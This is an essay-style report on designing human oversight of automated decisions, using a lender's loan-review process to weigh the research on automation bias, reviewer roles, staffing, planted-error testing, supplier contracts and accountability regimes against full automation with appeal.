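Reviewers also need to know what they are responsible for. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 41 answers to each of two exercises, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for a clear account of their role and responsibilities. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer that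 the AI tended to mark too generously. The workshops were discussions, not a trial, so they don't show that clearer duties would have improved the marking, but they do suggest that reviewers with so little time need more specific instructions than being told they are responsible for accuracy.

A lender could test whether accountability improves review by telling a random half of its reviewers that a senior colleague will recheck ten of their decisions each week, drawn equally from confirmations and overrides. It could then compare both groups on applications with planted errors. At ten minutes per case, rechecking would take under two hours per reviewer per week. The lender would also need to measure how often reviewers override correct results, because anxious reviewers might override more often in general.

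### Training and exposure to failures

Training can mean a warning, a course or practice with a tool that makes mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed advice misled physicians who had taken a course on AI. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial included none, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

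Practice with failures has a better rationale, since people may not believe that a tool makes mistakes until they have seen some. But they may not recognize the mistakes they see. In the heart-sounds trial, 20 of the 40 recommendations each physician received were wrong, and few physicians noticed because nobody told them which ones. Some apparently concluded that their own hearing was at fault. A training exercise would have to reveal the right answer after each case, and preferably show what in the recording or file should have alerted them to the error.

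The training would also need a realistic error rate. A trainee who sees a wrong recommendation in every second case may start overriding good ones in real work. The most useful practice is probably specific to the tool, such as twenty payslips in formats it tends to misread, mixed with many it reads correctly. The reviewer would learn where to look, which is more helpful than learning general suspicion.

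### Why the trials disagree

Making their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice helped people assess guilt from witness statements and choose teaching plans, but it did not help them classify heart sounds. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants that tested three different steps meant to force people to think before accepting AI advice. None of the steps reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

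Half of the recommendations were wrong in each trial, so the error rate does little to explain the difference between the teachers and the physicians. But it does affect whether the remedy is worth using, as the loan example shows.

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions. Experience helped radiologists do so with mammograms, but it made no detectable difference with heart sounds, where only 11 of the participants were experienced physicians. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and others, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. The dermatologists were judging images in their own field, so either their expertise or the task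 could account for the difference.

The task seems the more promising explanation. A trainee teacher who doubts the advice can point to the sentence about the pupil's notes, and a loan reviewer can point to the payslip. A physician who thinks she heard a murmur has only her impression as evidence against a tool she believes is 96 per cent accurate. If this is right, judging first should work better for the lender's misread documents than for its borderline credit risks. Researchers could test this by repeating the heart-sounds trial with some physicians who aren't told how accurate the tool is, and others who can see the murmur marked on the recording.

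In the table, confidence means confidence that the remedy would reduce wrong decisions in ordinary work.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Effect | Cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Yan; Schlicker and colleagues | 1.9 times the odds of a correct answer with misleading advice on teaching; no benefit with heart sounds | A separate judgement in every case | Moderate where the reviewer can check the evidence, low elsewhere |
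| Warning light based on other models | Qazi and colleagues | 7.6 points higher on six cases, three with planted errors | Running the other models; false alarms when errors are rare | Moderate, from one trial |
| List of possible diagnoses | Spitzer and colleagues | No clear gain; 63–80% followed a wrong first suggestion | About 210 words to read | Low |
| Step-by-step explanation | Spitzer and colleagues | 12.2 points above no AI, but wrong advice followed as often as with little explanation | About 190 words to read | Low as a way to catch errors |
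| Explanation that is quick to check | Five studies cited in *AI Watchdog* | Less over-reliance | Redesigning the screen | Moderate |
| Answering for accuracy | Indirect: Polish job centres and European recruiters | Unclear; may encourage agreement if only overrides attract questions | Under two hours of rechecking per reviewer per week | Low |
| General training in AI | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Trained physicians still lost 14 points with flawed advice | 20 hours per person | Low |
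| Practice with the tool's failures | Indirect: Schlicker and colleagues | Few noticed the failures without feedback | Preparing cases with known answers | Low without feedback, uncertain with it |

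## How a firm can define the roles of staff and tool

The remedies in those trials are designed for reviewers whose job is to catch wrong recommendations, but many firms have never decided whether that is their reviewers' job. Until a lender defines the job, it can't work out how much time reviewers need per case, what their screens should show or whether they are doing it well.

### What the reviewer is for

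Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might have. They wrote the list for policymakers, but a firm can use it too. The table applies it to the lender.

| Role | Example at the lender | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors, unusual cases and bias | Spots the misread payslip, or allows for a month in intensive care | Documents, time and the power to change the result; for bias, figures on many applicants |
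| Resilience | Keeps lending going, or stops it, when the software fails | The power to stop the software, and the skill to judge applications without it |
| Giving reasons | Explains the refusal to the nurse | Insight into how the software reached its result |
| Protecting dignity | Listens to the nurse's side | Contact with the applicant |
| Bearing accountability | Answers for the refusal | Authority, information, judgement and time |
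| Standing in | Lets the lender tell a regulator that a person was involved | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Permission to be slow |
| "Warm body" | Keeps her job | Only to be there |
| Interface | Enters the nurse's details and passes on the result | Access to the software and a clear way of explaining it |

These roles need different powers. Someone who only explains decisions must understand them, while someone who corrects errors must also be able to change them. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example of oversight without the necessary powers. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

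The lender's reviewer probably has most of the nine roles, and some of them conflict. She can't slow the process down and also finish a hundred cases a day, and she can't both check a file and phone the nurse in four minutes. It would be better to give her only one role, correcting errors and allowing for unusual circumstances. An analyst can look for bias, and an appeals officer can give reasons and listen. The lender can add friction without using a person, by holding each day's letters until the next morning.

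A firm should be honest about when it is giving staff a stand-in or warm-body role. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue that they are needed to correct errors, and that this argument hides other solutions, such as improving the algorithm. A lender may have good reasons to keep its staff employed, but it shouldn't count an employee as a safeguard on those grounds.

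### Two accounts of effective oversight

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and others. The reviewer must have a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it and "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to prevent harm. All four describe the reviewer at the moment of decision, because the EDPS chose to focus on real-time oversight, when a person can still stop a bad result from taking effect. The EDPS treats audits and samples mainly as ways to check that this oversight works.

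Gaube and colleagues build on the same 2024 paper but also count the work of the analyst and the compliance officer as oversight. If a reviewer notices that the software has misread three payslips from one hospital, correcting them meets the EDPS's conditions. Under their broader framework, she must also report the pattern to someone responsible for getting the software repaired. The EDPS does recommend using audit findings to improve the system, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in principle. But if a firm based its procedures on the four conditions alone, even excellent reviewers could keep correcting the same fault without reporting it for repair.

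Gaube and colleagues count a person's willingness to intervene as part of her capability, along with authority and skill, while the EDPS makes good intentions a separate condition. A lender can't inspect intentions, but it can check what it pays and praises staff for. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Many employees had the power to override the system but, according to the EDPS, processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number issued.

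Gaube and colleagues also provide a template in which a firm records, for each layer of oversight, who monitors what, how often, how they judge the risk, and what they may do about it. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps on paper, but nobody has tested whether firms that use it make fewer wrong decisions.

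### A role statement for the lender

A role statement can fit on one page. This example gives overall responsibility to a director of lending, who is senior to the credit-risk manager.

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| What the software may do | It may propose approval or refusal. It may send out approvals by itself for types of loan that the director has released from review, but never refusals. If two documents conflict, it passes the case to a reviewer without a proposal. |
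| Who decides | A reviewer decides every refusal and every other case that reaches her. |
| What the reviewer sees | She sees the application and documents first. Once she has entered the salary and a provisional decision, she sees the score and the figures the software used, next to images of the documents. |
| Who may override | Any reviewer may, without permission, if she names the document or fact that the software misread or lacked. If she only disagrees with how it weighed the facts, a second reviewer judges the case without seeing her answer. |
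| Who may stop the software | Any reviewer may hold a letter. The credit-risk manager may suspend the software for one type of application or for all, and must decide the same day if a reviewer reports a repeated error. |
| Who handles appeals | An appeals officer who took no part in the first decision speaks to the applicant and may reverse the result. |
| Who looks for patterns | An analyst compares errors and overrides across groups of applicants every month. |
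| Who answers for the whole | The director of lending, by name. She sets the workload, approves the supplier's contract and signs this statement. |

The rule on conflicting documents comes from the EDPS, which warns that automated systems often don't refer difficult cases to a person unless someone has designed them to. Its example is a welfare system that should alert an official when income records contradict what a claimant declared. The misread payslip and the nurse's bank statement conflict in the same way.

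The screen shows the documents first because judging before seeing the tool's output has worked best in trials where people could check the evidence. This order also helps the reviewer notice information, which Gaube and colleagues distinguish from having it and from interpreting it correctly. Asking her to type in the salary makes her notice a figure that was always available.

Reviewers need no permission to override the tool, because managers who must give permission can easily end up forbidding overrides. The EDPS reports that some local managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Requiring reviewers to name a fact when they override should reduce false overrides, but an experienced reviewer may sense that something is wrong with an application before she can say what it is. The second reviewer is there for those cases.

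More senior staff have more power to stop the software. Crootof and colleagues, for example, suggest that a diagnostic algorithm should respond differently to a doctor who notes one error, a head of practice who finds a pattern of errors, and a hospital administration deciding whether to use the tool at all. The appeals officer also needs real power, or she becomes like the clerk they describe at an American vehicle-licensing office, who can only tell people "that's all the computer will let me do".

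### How many cases a reviewer can handle

A lender with 500 cases to review in a seven-hour working day has about 50 seconds per case with one reviewer, or about four minutes with five. If a proper review takes eight minutes, 500 cases need 4,000 minutes, or 9.5 working days for one person, so the lender needs ten reviewers at work every day. If each is away for 15 per cent of the year on holiday, sick leave or training, it has to employ twelve.

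Eight minutes is an assumption, and the lender should replace it with a measurement. It could give reviewers old applications with known errors, allow four minutes for some and eight or twelve for others, and see when extra time stops helping them catch more errors. The time needed will vary with the kind of judgement. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether it shows a traffic offence. For the lender's reviewers, comparing two salary figures takes seconds, while deciding whether a gap in employment matters could take ten minutes.

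A lender that can't afford ten reviewers can have fewer cases reviewed. At eight minutes a case, five reviewers can handle 262 cases a day. If the software proposes 200 refusals and 300 approvals, they can review every refusal and 62 of the approvals. Those 62 should include any with conflicting documents, plus a random sample of the rest, because the software may give a wrong answer with high confidence. The other 238 approvals would go out without review, so the lender would need to meet the legal conditions for solely automated decisions.

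This plan prioritizes refusals because wrong ones usually go unnoticed. But a wrong approval can also harm the applicant by leaving her with a debt she can't repay. The director might therefore exempt only small loans from review.

The lender also needs a rule for busy days. If an advertising campaign brings in 700 applications, the easiest response is to spend less time on each one, which can happen without anyone approving it. The role statement should fix the minutes per case and let the queue grow. The director then has to choose openly between accepting a delay, adding staff and exempting more loans from review.

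### Testing review with planted errors

Airports use Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, to measure whether security screeners are paying attention. The system inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, and the screener learns immediately whether she found or missed each one. This keeps her alert when real threats are rare and shows the airport what share of the fictional weapons she finds.

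The lender can do the same with invented applications that contain a known error. If each of its five reviewers gets one a day, it will have 100 results in four weeks. If reviewers catch 62, the estimated catch rate is 62 per cent. The usual formula for the margin of error on a share *p* of *n* cases is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.62 and *n* = 100, this gives about 0.095, so the true rate probably lies between 52 and 72 per cent. That is precise enough to show that the reviewers miss a substantial share of errors, but not to judge small improvements. If the lender redesigns the screen and the next 100 tests give 70 per cent, the rise could easily be due to chance. The results are even less suitable for ranking staff, because each reviewer has had only 20 tests, which leaves her rate uncertain by about 21 points either way.

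The result also depends on which errors the lender plants. Suppose 50 of the planted errors were misread figures, of which reviewers caught 45, and 50 were cases where the software lacked an important fact, of which they caught 17. The overall catch rate is 62 per cent. But if four-fifths of the software's real errors are of the second kind, the catch rate in ordinary work is about 45 per cent. The lender should use errors it has found in appeals and audits, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

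A firm can use ordinary work to measure the false override rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change. Ordinary work provides plenty of correct recommendations. Five reviewers handle more than 1,000 cases a week and override few of them, so a senior colleague can judge every override again. If reviewers wrongly changed 20 out of 1,000 correct recommendations, the rate is 2 per cent, give or take about 1 point. Planted errors don't measure this rate, and testing 100 correct recommendations would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers wrongly changed two of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per cent.

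Reviewers should know that the tests exist, but not which cases are tests. The lender must make sure that no invented application leads to a real loan or affects its lending figures. The tests may themselves improve attention by making errors less rare. If 2 per cent of a reviewer's 52 daily cases contain an error, the reviewer meets about one real error a day, and one planted case a day doubles that. The lender should keep running the tests, because the catch rate might fall if they stopped.

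### Logs, targets and practice

An override log usually records who changed a result and why. The EDPS suggests that operators might have to explain why they reject an output. If the lender asks for reasons only for overrides, a busy reviewer has a reason to agree with the software, because she can do so with one click instead of writing a paragraph. The lender should make both equally easy, for example by asking for one line naming the decisive document whether she confirms or overrides the result.

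Staff will write honest reasons in the log only if the firm doesn't use it to catch them out. The EDPS advises firms to look for causes in the workload, the procedures and the design of the alerts before blaming a reviewer who misses an error. The lender, for example, would ask why its screen let anyone confirm a salary of 320 for a full-time nurse. A reviewer who never opens a document is still at fault, but the lender shouldn't conclude from a single missed error that a reviewer is careless.

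A firm should not give anyone a target for agreeing with the tool. In an extreme example, UnitedHealth allegedly required staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of nH Predict's projections. A speed target can also encourage agreement, because agreeing is faster than overriding. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. A firm should not set a target for overrides either. If the lender wanted its reviewers to override 5 per cent of recommendations and the software was wrong in 2 per cent, they could reach the target only by overriding some correct recommendations.

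Penalties from outside the firm can also discourage overrides. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithmic score before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The supplier says the score doesn't replace a doctor's judgement, but Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. A lender can't change the criminal law, but it can promise in writing not to punish a reviewer when a loan she approved isn't repaid, provided she recorded a sound reason for approving it.

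The lender can judge reviewers on whether their decisions were right by having colleagues decide a random sample of the applications again. This can also give reviewers practice without the tool. Each reviewer could spend about half an hour a day on four of these applications, without seeing the score or the colleague's decision. The EDPS calls such independent double-checking a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". Its main objection to sampling is that it finds errors only after they have done harm. The lender can avoid this by holding its letters until the next morning, so that a disagreement can still change the result.

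The evidence that reviewers lose skill is mixed, so practice alone might not justify the cost. But the lender also needs the second opinions, and it needs staff who can judge applications when the software fails. The EDPS cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had too little training in flying by hand in those conditions. Loan officers have more time than pilots, but if the software is down for a week, they will still have 2,500 applications to judge.

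All this takes time from ordinary review. Each day, five planted cases and second opinions on 20 others use 25 of the 262 places, leaving 237. After the 200 refusals, the reviewers can check 37 approvals instead of 62.

### What to ask of the supplier

The lender can't tell whether review is worthwhile without knowing how often the software is wrong. Its contract should require the supplier to disclose the software's error rates, with separate figures for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and for each type of document and group of applicants. A single accuracy figure of 98 per cent could hide the software's failure to read payslips in one hospital's format. The contract should also require new figures before every update, because an update can make earlier tests of reviewers useless.

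An error rate doesn't reveal how the software works, so suppliers can disclose it even if their methods are trade secrets. A more serious problem for the lender is that the supplier measured the rate on other lenders' customers, and it may not hold for its own. The lender should test the software on a sample of its past applications whose documents have been checked. The contract should allow this test and let the lender report problems to its regulator.

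A contract can also borrow an idea from American railway rules. According to Crootof and colleagues, companies assessing a system's safety must record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what people actually do. A supplier might promise that only 1 per cent of decisions will be wrong after review. If its software is wrong in 2.5 per cent of cases, the supplier is assuming that reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors and never change a right result to a wrong one. If tests show that reviewers catch only 40 per cent, at least 1.5 per cent of decisions will be wrong. With the assumption in the contract, the lender can see whether the software or the review has fallen short, and the two companies can agree in advance what happens in each case.

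### A named senior manager

Dividing duties carefully can still leave nobody responsible for the whole system. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for this. A supplier could meet its design duties and a lender could follow the instructions, but the system as a whole could still fail. The role statement therefore names one director as responsible for the whole system.

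Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the people in a financial firm's most senior jobs, and each must have a written statement of her responsibilities. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms, including many consumer lenders, since December 2019. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can take action against a senior manager if her firm broke a rule in the area she managed and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that she failed to take those steps.

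The rules also cover work a firm has handed to a supplier. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its outsourcing adequately. A director of lending who accepted her software supplier's accuracy figures without testing them could face similar criticism.

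Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has covered banks since March 2024, also requires named executives to take reasonable steps. A bank must cut the variable pay of an executive who fails in her duties, and regulators can disqualify her. The regime relies more on these penalties than on fines.

These regimes are broader and less detailed than the lender's role statement. They assign responsibility by area of business, so a director could be responsible for lending without knowing who had set a quota of a hundred cases a day. The role statement supplies that detail and would also be good evidence of reasonable steps. But the regimes punish managers without compensating customers, so they would do little for the nurse.

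Naming a director could also just move the moral crumple zone higher up the firm. If the finance department decides how many reviewers she may hire and another department chose the software, she will take the blame for decisions she didn't make. She should refuse to sign unless she controls the workload and can suspend the software and end the contract.

### Review or full automation with appeal

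The tests may show that review is not useful for some applications. With a catch rate of 62 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the software is wrong in more than about 3 per cent of cases. If the software were wrong in only 1 per cent of small loans to existing customers, reviewers would correct about 6 errors in 1,000 such cases, overturn about 20 correct decisions and spend 19 working days doing so.

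The lender could automate these decisions, including refusals, and use the 19 days to hear about 265 half-hour appeals. The nurse could then appeal and point out the misread salary herself. Automating the decisions would also be more honest than keeping a symbolic human check, and would give her the legal safeguards that apply to solely automated decisions. Crootof and colleagues accept that audits, published reasons and a right to contest decisions can sometimes achieve more than a person in the loop.

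The case against depends largely on how many wrongly refused applicants appeal. If 30 per cent appeal and 90 per cent of them succeed, appeals correct 27 per cent of wrong refusals, less than half the share that reviewers would catch. Appeals would match the reviewers only if about 69 per cent of these applicants appealed. Many won't, because they assume the refusal was right, are too busy or have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A successful appeal may also come too late to save the nurse's house.

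Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them didn't check. If they didn't answer, the agency began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. No one has reported that the agency assigned cases to staff at random, so the difference may not all be due to the reviewers. The episode is still a strong argument against treating silence as agreement. It is an equally strong argument against relying on reviewers to make up for a very inaccurate tool, since so many of the accusations they reviewed were still wrong.

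Audits can find some of the errors that nobody appeals. The EDPS objects that sampling does nothing for people outside the sample, and recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure. The lender could also make it much easier to appeal. Wrongly refused applicants would probably appeal more often if the refusal letter said "we calculated your monthly income as 320" and gave a phone number than if it mentioned only a score.

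For small loans, automation with audit and appeal seems better than human review that adds errors, because a wrong refusal does limited harm and an applicant can get an answer the same day. Automation is much harder to defend for mortgages, where a delay can cause someone to lose a home. A mortgage lender should first try to improve human review, for example by sending reviewers only the cases with conflicting documents.

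Some software shouldn't be used in either way. The EDPS argues that human oversight can't make up for a tool that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and Green's institutional oversight would require evidence that a tool works before anyone used it. The lender's practice cases provide some of that evidence, because they show how well its staff judge applications alone. For example, the software might be wrong about 15 per cent of self-employed applicants, while reviewers catch 30 per cent of those errors and wrongly change 4 per cent of correct results. Review would then lower the error rate to about 14 per cent. But if the same staff are wrong in only 8 per cent of cases without the software, the lender should switch it off for self-employed applicants.
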